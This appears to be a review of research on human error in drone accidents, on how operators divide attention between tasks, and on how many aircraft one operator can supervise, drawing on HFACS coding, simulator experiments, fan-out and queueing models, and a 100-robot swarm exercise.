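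Defenders of HFACS reply that it was designed to stop investigators from blaming only the operator. Working through the higher tiers requires investigators to ask what made the error likely. The Air Force's own instruction states that "Human Factors is not just about humans" and directs investigators to examine tools, tasks and surroundings. The results partly support this defence, since investigators cited organizational processes 50 times in the 88 accidents, more often than cognitive factors. Carrigan and colleagues also used HFACS to look beyond the operator's error in the Nogales crash.

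But hindsight can also bias the coding of poor supervision, because a decision to pair two inexperienced crew members looks worse after a crash than after many uneventful flights.

El Safany and Bromfield raise a different objection, that HFACS omits automation, manufacturing faults and failed communications. This is only partly fair to the military version, which lets investigators code equipment that misled or hindered the crew, as they did in 31 of the 88 accidents. But HFACS has no code for a purely mechanical engine failure, so it cannot by itself show how human causes compare with mechanical ones.

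### Do coders agree?

Taranto tested the coding on 12 of the 88 accidents, chosen at random. A specialist in aerospace medicine and an aerospace physiologist each read the reports and coded them from scratch. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

For the four tiers, the two new coders agreed completely with each other, but each had a kappa of only 0.53 with the original investigators. For the 20 categories, the new coders had a kappa of 0.84 with each other, and of 0.67 and 0.59 with the investigators. Taranto considered this agreement moderate to good and accepted the investigators' coding of the remaining 76 accidents.

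That is a reasonable defence of counts by category, but not of counts of channelized attention, which is a nanocode. Taranto did not analyse nanocodes separately because agreement at that level had been "historically poor". Coders therefore agree well enough for statistics only at a level too coarse to isolate attention.

The test also could not detect errors in the original inquiries, because the new coders worked from the reports of those inquiries. If an investigator never asked what the pilot was looking at, all three coders would agree there was no evidence of inattention. This problem is worse for the Australian data. Investigators had examined only 10 of the 290 occurrences, and the rest were pilots' own accounts, coded by one person. None of the 100 human-factors cases received a code for supervision or organization. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System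 Safety Occurrences* attributes this to the many small owner-operated firms in the industry, but a pilot's short report is also unlikely to analyse the company's management.

Comparisons over time are even harder because the coding scheme has changed. Until 2006, Air Force analysts used a different taxonomy with more than 360 elements and weighted each from 0 (present but not a factor) to 4 (causal). Taranto's data record only whether a code was present, so a minor distraction counts as much as a decisive one.

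### The flights that did not crash

To know whether absorption in the mission makes a crash more likely, one has to know how often crews are absorbed in it and land safely. Let f be the share of accidents in which the crew was absorbed in the mission, and e the share of all flying time that crews spend in that state. The accident rate in that state, divided by the rate the rest of the time, is

f(1 − e) / e(1 − f)

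Suppose 40% of accidents happen while crews are absorbed in the mission. If crews spend 10% of their flying time in that state, the risk is six times as high as at other times. If they spend 40%, the risk is the same. If they spend 70%, which is conceivable on a long surveillance flight, the risk is less than a third as high. The share of accidents alone therefore doesn't show whether accidents are more or less likely when crews are absorbed.

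The services record flying hours, so analysts can calculate accident rates for a whole fleet. Taranto gives lifetime rates of 7.58 accidents per 100,000 hours for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper. None of these studies has a matching record of what crews attended to during ordinary hours. El Safany and Bromfield's finding that 62% of accidents happened to operators with less than 20 hours on the type has a similar problem, because novices may have more accidents per hour or may just do most of the flying.

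Accident records also leave out successful recoveries. A pilot who notices the wrong height after nine minutes and climbs has had the same lapse as one who notices too late, but no accident board will examine it. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* cites a New Zealand study which found that operators had reported fewer than 15% of their drone incidents from 2015 to 2022. Their most common reason for not reporting an incident was that they did not think it was serious. El Safany and Bromfield found that operators attempted no recovery in 35 events. That could mean that operators seldom try, or that those who try tend to succeed and so don't appear in accident reports.

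NASA's confidential reporting system could fill part of this gap. DroneLife puts the system's total at nearly 700 drone reports by 2025 and claims that a growing share concern operators' mental limits. Its example, a drone that touches a power line because of "pilot workload saturation", is a composite of several reports. Reporting is voluntary, so even a full count would not show how often such lapses happen.

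### How many Predator crashes could the 2007 claim cover?

The accident counts give a rough upper limit for the "numerous Predator crashes" that Cummings and colleagues wrote about in 2007. The Air Force had 30 Class A Predator accidents by the end of fiscal year 2006, and its Safety Center attributed 18 of them mainly to operators. At most 18 could fit the claim, unless crews' attention also contributed to accidents that the Safety Center attributed to equipment or maintenance. The true number is probably well below 18, because missed checklist steps, gaps in knowledge and poor coordination also led operators to crash.

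Nullmeyer and colleagues confirm that investigators often cited channelized attention and task misprioritization in the accidents of 2004 to 2006, which supports the view that attention was a recurring problem on the Predator before 2007. But the citations don't show whether crews had neglected an inner loop for an outer one, because investigators use the same code for channelized attention whatever the crew was attending to. For example, the October 2009 crash and the one at Creech both count as channelized attention, but only the crew in the October 2009 crash had an urgent mission.

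Manning and colleagues mention an even earlier case, a Predator that iced up and crashed in Bosnia in April 1999. According to the accident report, the pilots became too focused on the severe weather and lost control. But ice on the wings directly threatens control of the aircraft, so it isn't clear that the weather was the wrong thing to focus on.

To count the crashes that fit the claim, someone would have to read the full narratives and record which loop needed attention and which received it. Nullmeyer and colleagues, who had access to the Air Force's safety reports, warn that analysts who count codes without reading the accompanying discussion are likely to misinterpret them. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this work, because the Air Force releases its accident board reports but not its more detailed safety investigations.

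## What do experiments show when one person must fly, search and monitor at once?

In a simulator, researchers choose when each event happens and record whether the pilot notices it, so they can count the harmless lapses that accident records leave out.

Christopher Wickens, whose SEEV model predicts where people look, ran a series of such experiments with Stephen Dixon at the University of Illinois, under a US Army contract. The Army's Hunter and Shadow aircraft each needed one person to fly and another to work the camera. The Army wanted a single operator to do both jobs, and eventually to do them for several aircraft. In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (2002), Wickens and Dixon tested 18 student pilots with one aircraft. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (2003), Wickens, Dixon and Chang compared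 controlling one aircraft with controlling two. The 2003 abstract gives 24 pilots, but the methods section and the statistics are consistent with 36.

### Three jobs on one screen

Each mission had ten legs of 10 to 12 kilometres, and the pilot had three jobs:

- The pilot steered to an assigned target, put the aircraft into an orbit, zoomed in and answered a question, such as which side of a building the tanks were on.
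- On the way, the pilot searched the camera view for a camouflaged bunker, which was hard to see without looking straight at it. There was one on each leg.
- The pilot also watched four gauges. A failure occurred when a bar drifted into a red zone, where it stayed for about 30 seconds. The pilot had to press a button, identify the gauge and type in the aircraft's position.

These jobs correspond to the navigation loop, the mission loop and health monitoring. The flight-control loop needed no attention because the simulator fixed the height at 6,000 feet and the speed at 70 knots, with no wind. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a busy pilot would let an aircraft stall or descend into a hill.

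Pilots flew with no aid, with sound or with an autopilot. In the sound condition, a voice read out the instructions for each leg and an alarm sounded whenever a gauge failed. In the autopilot condition, the pilot typed in the target's coordinates and the aircraft flew straight there. The 18 pilots in the 2002 experiment flew in all three conditions. In the 2003 experiment, each pilot flew in only one condition, but did one mission with a single aircraft and another with two. Each aircraft had its own monitor, joystick and keypad.

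### The cost of a second aircraft

In the table, each cell gives the 2003 result with one aircraft and then with two.

| Job and measure | No aid | Sound | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: typical distance off course | 2,785 m → 2,796 m | 2,775 m → 2,766 m | 0 → 0 |
| Mission: time to report on an assigned target | 28.8 s → 29.1 s | 21.9 s → 26.9 s | 21.2 s → 25.6 s |
| Mission: bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
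| Gauges: failures noticed | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Gauges: time to notice a failure | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |

Adding a second aircraft hurt the search for bunkers most. Some bunkers never crossed the camera's view because the pilot had steered off the line. Of the bunkers that did, unaided pilots found 76% with one aircraft and 52% with two. With two aircraft, they also took almost four seconds longer to notice a failure on the gauges. They missed more failures too, although that difference was not statistically significant. Steering and reports on assigned targets did not get significantly worse.

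Pilots also asked to see or hear their instructions again more often with two aircraft. The published table gives the two-aircraft figures on a different scale, apparently as totals for ten legs. If so, requests rose from 2.9 to about 4.2 a leg without an aid, and from 1.5 to 1.9 with the autopilot.

The researchers had told the pilots to give all the tasks equal priority, but Wickens and colleagues concluded that pilots protected the ones they regarded as primary. A lapse in those tasks would also be obvious, since the pilot had to reach each assigned target and answer a question about it. Lapses in the other tasks were easier to miss, because a bunker that the pilot overlooked passed out of view and a gauge reset itself after 30 seconds.

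This need not contradict the claim that crews neglect an inner loop for an outer one, even though navigation stayed steady while performance on part of the mission fell. The pilots had to navigate to reach an assigned target, so the two loops were not really competing. Navigation was also imprecise from the start. An error of 2.8 kilometres is large on a leg of 10 to 12 kilometres, and it was harmless only because there was nothing to hit.

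Under the random-glance formula, missing 15% of failures that last 30 seconds implies one successful glance at the gauges every 16 seconds on average, and missing 27% implies one every 23 seconds. If glances were random, pilots would have taken about 10.5 and 11.8 seconds to notice the failures they caught, but they took 7.2 and 10.9. With one aircraft, pilots noticed the failures they caught sooner than the formula predicts from the share they missed, perhaps because their checks bunched together in quiet moments.

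### Announcing a task or removing it

With the alarm, adding a second aircraft hardly affected how well pilots monitored the gauges. The spoken instructions had a more limited benefit for the mission. Among pilots flying one aircraft, those who heard the instructions asked for a repeat 1.8 times a leg, compared with 2.9 times for those who had to read them, but they did not steer or report significantly better. They found fewer bunkers than the unaided pilots, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

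When pilots controlled two aircraft, the autopilot raised the share of bunkers they found from 40% to 79%. Part of this gain was artificial, because the researchers had placed every bunker on the straight line between targets, and the autopilot never left that line. Among bunkers that crossed the camera's view, the gain was still 27 percentage points. The autopilot group also noticed more gauge failures than the unaided group. Wickens and colleagues count this as a benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant, although the corresponding improvement in 2002 was.

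Eye movements help explain why the autopilot freed more attention than the alarm. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded where student pilots looked in a very similar mission. Without an alarm, the pilots spent about 13% of their looking time on the gauges and 37% on the map. A perfect alarm cut the gauges' share to about 6%, so it freed only about seven percentage points. (The published shares add up to between 104% and 111%, so they are approximate.)

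The pilot also still has to respond to an alarm once it sounds. In the 2003 experiment, pilots took about 9 to 12 seconds in every condition to identify a failed gauge and type in the position. The autopilot, by contrast, removed most of the work of flying. The pilot still had to check the aircraft's position now and then, but no longer had to remember coordinates, judge the heading or correct it by hand.

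This advantage depends on an autopilot that the pilot can safely ignore. The autopilot in these experiments never failed. Wickens and colleagues expected "substantial problems" in controlling two aircraft with unreliable automation, but they did not test this.

### One channel, one pool or several?

The 2003 experiment also tested three accounts of how people divide their attention. Suppose adjusting the throttle takes 20 seconds and banking the aircraft takes 10.

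According to single-channel theory, the mind works on one task at a time, so a 20-second task and a 10-second task take at least 30 seconds together. In single-resource theory, tasks share one pool of mental effort. A pilot can do both tasks together in about 20 seconds if they are easy enough, and performance suffers only when their combined demand exceeds the pool. Multiple-resource theory, which Wickens helped develop, divides the pool, so that listening and looking draw on partly separate resources, as do speaking and moving the hands. A pilot should therefore manage a visual task and a spoken one better than two visual tasks of the same difficulty.

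Strict single-channel theory fit the results poorly. It predicts that the loss from steering by hand instead of using the autopilot should roughly double with a second aircraft. Hand steering reduced the share of bunkers found by 35 percentage points with one aircraft and 39 with two. The theory also predicts that tasks queue, so if a task on the second monitor arrives one second earlier, while the pilot is still busy on the first, it should wait one second longer. Wickens and colleagues found no such relation (the correlation was 0.13, while the theory predicts a strong negative one).

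The researchers found that pilots finished the earlier task faster when the later one arrived soon after it, and suggested that the pilots were making an extra effort. But the analysis included only pairs of tasks that overlapped. If the later task arrives long after the earlier one, the two can overlap only when the earlier one takes a long time, so the same pattern would appear without any extra effort.

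The results are still consistent with a weaker version of the theory, in which pilots switch between tasks and can look at only one place at a time. Pairs of tasks on the two monitors usually took longer than the sum of their separate times, which suggests that switching itself took time. Neither experiment recorded eye movements, and very fast switching can look like doing two things at once, as Wickens and Dixon acknowledged in 2002.

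To test single-resource theory, the researchers scored the demand of each task and added the scores of tasks done at the same time. For example, setting a new course (1.7) while watching the gauges (0.3) came to 2.0, the same as cruising (1.0) while searching (0.7) and watching the gauges (0.3). Across the six combinations of aid and number of aircraft, these totals were strong predictors of requests for instructions (a correlation of 0.96) and bunkers found (0.93), weaker predictors of the share of failures noticed (0.49), and poor predictors of the time taken to notice them (0.18). Each correlation rests on only six points, and the researchers had assigned the scores themselves.

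The totals were least accurate for the gauges because they took little account of whether a pilot learned of a failure by eye or by ear. Multiple-resource theory emphasizes this difference, which had a large effect. With the alarm, pilots could also inspect a target on one monitor and deal with a gauge on the other in less time than the two tasks took separately, although this happened too rarely to test statistically.

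But a version of multiple-resource theory in IMPRINT, the Army's workload software, wrongly predicted that the sound condition would improve the search for bunkers. The software could estimate how much capacity an aid would free, but not which task the pilot would use it for. Wickens and colleagues concluded that a good model needs parts of all three theories. That seems right, though a model with so many parts can explain most results after the fact.

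### Could the pilots have looked away?

In a 2002 experiment, pilots took about seven seconds longer to deal with a gauge failure while inspecting a bunker than in quiet flight, and ten seconds longer while inspecting an assigned target. The alarm made no significant difference during these inspections, although the pilots could presumably hear it. Wickens and Dixon called this cognitive tunnelling, a term close to what accident investigators call channelized attention.

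Gauge failures also interfered with the search for bunkers. Unaided pilots normally found 50% of bunkers, but only 17% when a gauge had failed just before the bunker came into view. With the alarm, pilots dealt with the gauge sooner, and most of this loss disappeared.

In the 2003 experiment, pilots with the alarm noticed nearly every failure, even during inspections. The researchers attributed the improvement to the prizes they had added, $10 and $5 for the two best pilots in each group of six. They inferred that tunnelling is largely a choice and that pilots can avoid it if they have enough reason to.

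That inference is weak because the two experiments also differed in their pilots and designs, and nobody assigned pilots at random to fly with or without a prize. There were also too few failures in each phase of flight to test the phases separately. The crew of Eastern flight 401 had far more at stake than a $10 prize, and they still did not notice in time that the altimeter showed them descending.

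### Alerts that are sometimes wrong

An alert can fail to sound when something is wrong (a miss) or sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). Designers can make one error less common by changing the alert's threshold, but this makes the other more common. They usually accept more false alarms to avoid misses.

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways operators depend on an alert. Reliance means leaving the gauges alone while the alert is silent, and compliance means responding promptly when it sounds. Misses should reduce reliance, and false alarms should reduce compliance.

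The 2005 eye-tracking experiment tested this with 39 student pilots, though most of its statistics seem to cover only about 30. Each pilot had no alert, a perfect alert, or one of two imperfect alerts. Over ten failures, one imperfect alert gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave one false alarm and three misses. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, "busy" means the pilot was inspecting a target.

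| | No alert | Perfect | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time on the camera view | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Looking time on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before the first look, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures noticed, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond, when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Pilots whose alert tended to miss failures watched the gauges more, and the camera view less, than pilots with no alert. When the alert sounded, they looked immediately. Pilots who expected false alarms were slow to look, and Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then spent about seven more seconds checking whether the alert was true.

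Both imperfect alerts were worse than none when the pilot was busy. In quiet flight, every group noticed every failure, and pilots with alerts responded faster than those without. An alert tested only in quiet conditions would therefore have looked useful.

These percentages come from only a few failures per pilot. The 19-second delay without an alert is also puzzling, because the same group responded after 11.5 seconds on average. The pilots may have noticed some failures in their peripheral vision, or the two averages may cover different failures.

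Reliance and compliance were not fully separate either. Pilots who expected false alarms watched the gauges almost as much as pilots with no alert, even though false alarms should not affect monitoring while the alert is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 undergraduates to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while judging whether a hard-to-read gauge was out of range. Some had no alert to help them, some had a perfect one, and others had one that gave either 32 false alarms or 32 misses over 80 trials. The false-alarm group steered worse than the perfect-alert group even before any alert had sounded, which suggests that distrust drew their attention to the gauge. They were also worse than the no-alert group at telling real failures from normal readings, while the group whose alert missed failures did not differ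 significantly from the no-alert group on that measure.

False alarms therefore seem to do more damage overall than misses, because they weaken both kinds of dependence. This supports the suspicion that the crew at Creech would have been ignoring a fixed-height terrain alert by the tenth approach. Designers should not necessarily prefer misses, though, because a missed terrain warning can destroy the aircraft, whereas a missed gauge failure in the simulator had almost no consequences for the pilot.

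### Student pilots and real crews

Wickens and colleagues gave "only a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one person can control two aircraft. Their pilots were aged 18 to 25 and had practised for 10 to 12 minutes. Experienced crews would probably divide their attention better, because practice teaches them how often each display changes and how much each change matters. The two monitors were also far enough apart that pilots usually had to turn their heads, so a more compact display might reduce the drop in performance when a second aircraft is added.

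Other features of the experiments probably made the lapses rarer than they would be in service. Gauges failed several times in a mission of about an hour, so pilots had good reason to keep checking them. Real engines and data links can run for many shifts without a fault, so the SEEV model predicts that crews would check them less.

A simulated mission of about an hour is also short compared with a surveillance shift, so it gives little guidance on how operators perform in the sixth hour of a quiet flight. In the 2002 experiment, unaided pilots' steering errors were 61% larger over the last five legs than over the first five. The pilots may have tired, or they may have chosen to give more attention to the other tasks. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cite an earlier experiment in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about 32 minutes, but note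 that switching between different kinds of task might slow such a decline, because each mental resource can recover while the operator uses another.

*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment on how an aid's tendency towards one kind of error affects people's trust in it and dependence on it when they try to prevent simulated drones from colliding. It extends the work on alerts but does not replicate the two-aircraft experiment of 2003, which used a different task.

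The order in which tasks suffered is likely to carry over to real crews better than the percentages. People kept performing well on tasks with a visible result, but got worse at searching and checking. Nobody in these experiments had to check the aircraft's height above the ground ahead, as pilots of real aircraft must.

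## How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Student pilots in the Illinois experiments missed more bunkers with two aircraft than with one. Yet other researchers have reported one person supervising 12 missiles, or a swarm of 100 robots. These results can all be correct, because the vehicles differed greatly in how much help they needed. Estimates of how many aircraft one person can supervise therefore usually start with how long an aircraft can fly without help and how long the operator takes to help it.

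### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long an aircraft can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) traces both measures to Olsen and Goodrich's work on ground robots.

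Suppose an aircraft can fly for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it. During those 120 seconds, the operator can help six other aircraft for 20 seconds each. Counting the one that is flying by itself, the operator can supervise seven. Researchers call this number fan-out (FO):

FO = NT/IT + 1

An aircraft flown by hand has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1. Automation raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time, shortening interactions, or both.

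Nehme and Cummings point out that the formula does not account for two aircraft needing help at once. It also assumes that the operator is never idle while an aircraft needs help, and always attends to the right one.

### Three kinds of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for the time that aircraft spend waiting. They distinguish three sources of delay:

- An interaction wait occurs while the operator is working out what is wrong with an aircraft and telling it what to do.
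- A queueing wait occurs when an aircraft needs help but the operator is busy with another.
- A wait from lost situation awareness occurs when the operator does not realize that an aircraft needs help.

The interaction wait is already part of IT. Wait time (WT) is therefore the sum of the queueing waits and the waits from lost situation awareness, and the formula becomes

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In the example, 20 seconds of waiting per interaction reduces fan-out from seven to 120/40 + 1, which is four.

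Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated combat aircraft in an attack on air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Each had one of four scheduling aids, ranging from a table of text to a system that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it.

Waits caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction waits and 35 seconds for queueing waits. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threatened area without redirecting it. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

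The researchers counted a wait as lost awareness only if the operator was not working on anything else, so a measure of how busy the operators were would have recorded most of the waiting as spare time. This fits the earlier accidents, in which crews could have checked the aircraft's height in a few seconds but did not.

Including the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% with the most automated aid and by up to 67% with the others. These percentages are rough because only three people used each aid. In the harder session, people whose aid recommended schedule changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

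### Why delays grow so quickly

Nehme and Cummings model the operator as the only server in a queue. Aircraft join the queue when they need help, and the operator deals with them one at a time. Nehme and Cummings assume only that people solve complex problems one at a time, so the model is compatible with the finding that people can sometimes combine simple tasks.

The length of the queue depends on utilization (u), the share of time in which the operator is busy. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and

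average wait = IT × u/(1 − u)

If interactions take 20 seconds, the average wait is 20 seconds at 50% utilization, 80 seconds at 80%, and 380 seconds at 95%. The wait grows steeply because the operator can clear a backlog only in time that would otherwise be free. Raising utilization from 90% to 95% adds little work but halves that free time.

Delays are less severe with a small team of aircraft, because an aircraft that is already waiting makes no new requests. The table shows results from a standard queueing model for a fixed team, using the same example. Neglect times average 120 seconds and interactions average 20 seconds, and both vary randomly.

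| Aircraft | Utilization | Chance that the operator is busy when an aircraft needs help | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 14% | 3 s |
| 4 | 53% | 41% | 11 s |
| 5 | 64% | 53% | 16 s |
| 6 | 74% | 64% | 23 s |
| 7 | 81% | 74% | 32 s |
| 10 | 96% | 92% | 69 s |

If requests were perfectly scheduled, one operator could handle seven aircraft without any of them waiting. When requests come at random, they wait 32 seconds on average, even though the operator is free for almost a fifth of the time. The first few aircraft add only a few seconds each to the average wait, but beyond ten, each additional aircraft adds 16 to 20 seconds.

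Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilization. In this example, the operator would stay below 70% with five aircraft but not with six. The table is still optimistic because it leaves out lost situation awareness, which caused most of the waiting in the experiment.

### Four aircraft, or twelve?

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings and colleagues also recorded the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each experiment they surveyed. The table lists that number beside their ratings of the two outer loops. "Consent" means management by consent (the automation acts if approved), and "exception" means management by exception (it acts unless vetoed).

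| Vehicles and task | Navigation loop | Mission loop | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small surveillance aircraft, no aid | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| The same, with an alarm | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Aircraft searching for targets | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft, design study | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
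| Search munitions | Fully automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Exception | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |

Cummings and colleagues concluded that one operator's capacity is four or five vehicles under management by consent, and rises to between 8 and 12 only with management by exception in the navigation or mission loop. The table supports this only loosely. The experiment with 12 missiles used management by consent in the mission loop, while one of the experiments with four aircraft used management by exception for some navigation. The clearer difference is that the missiles and munitions needed no help with navigation.

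Unlike surveillance aircraft, missiles and munitions fly one way at high speed, so an operator has little time to do more than choose their goals. An air traffic controller can handle 11 aircraft partly because each has a pilot on board.

The numbers also depend on what the researchers chose to test. The experiments with small surveillance aircraft gave each person at most two, so they could not have found a higher capacity. In most of the studies, experts judged whether performance was acceptable, without a common standard. All the experiments used simulators, and Cummings and colleagues caution that they do not claim a theoretical maximum for any level of automation.

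The estimate of five combat aircraft comes from Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, who tied capacity to the cost of a mission. They combined results from people in a simulator with a computer search for low-cost plans. A team with too few aircraft misses targets, while one with too many spends more on fuel and also misses targets because of delays by the operator. The model predicted that performance would be best with two to four aircraft and deteriorate significantly beyond about five, so the best number for the mission was lower than the most a person could handle.

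Speed and complexity change the limit too. In another simulation of attacks on air defences, operators' scores stopped rising at about 12 aircraft when the attacks were simple and the aircraft flew at 900 knots. The limit was about 8, a third lower, when the aircraft flew at 1,500 knots, or when they flew at 900 knots but some targets required several aircraft at once.

### Fifteen to watch, three to direct

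*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of experienced military drone operators. With moderate automation, an operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently, but could manage the mission and payload of only three.

"Supervise" here meant monitoring the aircraft's health. At first, five operators, with four to seven years' experience, each monitored five aircraft. They called up one aircraft's data at a time and compared 13 readings with a paper checklist. This took about five minutes per aircraft, so an operator checking all five in turn would return to each only every 25 minutes. The researchers then reached 15 aircraft per operator by redesigning the display and automating more of the checking.

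A claim that one person can look after 15 aircraft is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which control loops the person handles. The finding also does not mean that someone could monitor 15 aircraft while managing the missions of three, because both jobs take up that person's time.

Porat and colleagues then compared one operator with a team controlling the same number of vehicles. Teams generally did better, but a single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because a team then had to put effort into coordinating. The researchers came to see the ratio of operators to aircraft as a result of good design instead of its goal. They quote an earlier warning by Hancock and colleagues that one person controlling several aircraft shows "what design can do, not what design should do".

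### Mixed teams and unequal consequences

Fan-out is simplest to calculate when all the vehicles are alike. To study mixed teams, Nehme and Cummings simulated an operator with three vehicles, each of which needed about 10 seconds per interaction. They began with three identical aircraft, then replaced one with a boat that needed more attention, gave one aircraft a radio-relay task that needed less, or did both. No people took part. The third column of the table is a simple calculation of how much of the operator's time each team would take with no waiting and no time lost in switching between vehicles.

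| Team | Neglect times | Operator's time needed | Performance compared with identical aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical aircraft | 60, 60, 60 s | 43% | – |
| One boat | 30, 60, 60 s | 54% | Worse |
| One relay aircraft | 60, 60, 120 s | 36% | About the same, or better if the operator intervened often |
| One boat and one relay aircraft | 30, 60, 120 s | 47% | Worse |

The team with both a boat and a relay aircraft did worse than the team of identical aircraft, although its average neglect time was longer (70 seconds against 60). Nehme and Cummings suggested that the operator lost time switching between different vehicles, as their model assumed. Another possible reason, based on the third column, is that the boat needs help so often that the undemanding relay aircraft does not make up for it, which can't be seen from the average neglect time.

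In every team, a simulated operator who intervened twice as often as necessary was busier and achieved less. An operator who checks the inner loops too often may therefore keep other aircraft waiting. But the simulation was built on the assumption that situation awareness gets worse as utilization moves away from 50%, so its results are not independent evidence that busier operators lose awareness.

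Fan-out also treats all delays as equally serious. Two aircraft may have the same neglect time, but when it runs out, one may miss a few photographs and the other may crash into a hill. Nehme and Cummings weighted each vehicle by the importance of its task and tried serving the most important vehicle first. This made no significant difference to performance, probably because a vehicle in a team of three never has more than two others ahead of it. Prioritizing might matter more in a larger team.

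### Can anyone predict the best team size?

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested the fan-out formulas against people's performance. Twelve people supervised two, four, six or eight simulated ground robots that had to carry objects out of a maze within eight minutes. The number of objects collected levelled off at about six robots, and people lost significantly more robots in teams of six or eight than in teams of two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

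The original formula, NT/IT + 1, gave a different answer depending on which team the researchers measured. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, but neglect time grew considerably. People with two robots had time to spare, so they kept adjusting the robots' routes, while people with eight sent them deeper into the maze and left them alone for longer. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the operator's habits, and a trial with two vehicles can underestimate how many the same person could supervise.

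Adding wait time made the predictions more consistent but too low, possibly because the formula counts every second of waiting as a second of the operator's time. This makes sense when the operator has failed to notice a problem and is doing nothing useful. But when a robot is waiting in a queue, the operator is helping another robot, and the formula already counts that help as interaction time.

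Crandall and Cummings argued that a good prediction needs three groups of measures. Interaction efficiency covers how much a robot improves while it has the operator's attention and how long this takes. Neglect efficiency covers how well it performs when left alone. Attention allocation efficiency, which fan-out omits, covers how well the operator chooses which robot to help next. They used a simulation to estimate the best choices and found that people chose the right robot less often as the team grew.

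They then built a simulation that used all three groups of measures. It predicted the number of objects collected reasonably well, though its predictions were slightly too low. It was less accurate when they used measurements from two robots to predict the results for much larger teams, which is what someone planning to expand a fleet would need to do.

### Giving orders to a group

An operator can avoid much of the extra work of supervising more vehicles by giving tasks to a group. For example, the operator might request a search of an area and let software choose the vehicles, divide the area between them and plan their routes. The number of decisions the operator makes then depends mainly on the number of tasks, so a search with 12 vehicles may need no more orders than a search with three.

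Suppose an operator can direct a group of ten aircraft with one 20-second order, and the group can then fly for 120 seconds without another. The original fan-out formula gives seven groups, or 70 aircraft. But a faulty aircraft needs individual help. If each aircraft needs two minutes of it once an hour, 70 aircraft need 140 minutes of help every hour, which is more than two people could give. If each needs it once in 100 hours, the total is only 1.4 minutes per hour. The number of aircraft that one person can supervise in groups therefore depends largely on how often an aircraft needs individual help.

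The software can also give the operator more work. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Cummings and others in which an automated planner helped one person supervise a mixed network of vehicles. When the planner proposed new plans too often, workload rose and the system performed worse, even though the number of vehicles had not changed.

### One person and a swarm of 100 robots

The largest outdoor test of group control was part of OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a program run by the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines the program's final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and wheeled robots explored a mock town, looked for coded tags that stood for people, bombs and clues, and tried to secure a valuable target.

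A swarm commander wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the swarm using a model of the town. The commander could start a prepared mission plan or order a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software picked suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could swap with others automatically. A drone that a simulated enemy had disabled flew back to the launch area and landed. The automation handled many of the problems that would otherwise have waited for the commander.

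Two trained commanders worked in shifts. An algorithm estimated their workload from measurements of mental effort, speech, hearing and physical activity, and from a model of visual workload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% indicated overload. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time", and that the commanders completed their missions.

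Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, found no significant difference in pilots' workload between about 25 to 30 simulated delivery drones in flight and about 80 to 100. This is good evidence against a fixed limit of a dozen or so vehicles. Adams's earlier thesis work had suggested that one person could deploy only a limited number of robots, according to IEEE Spectrum.

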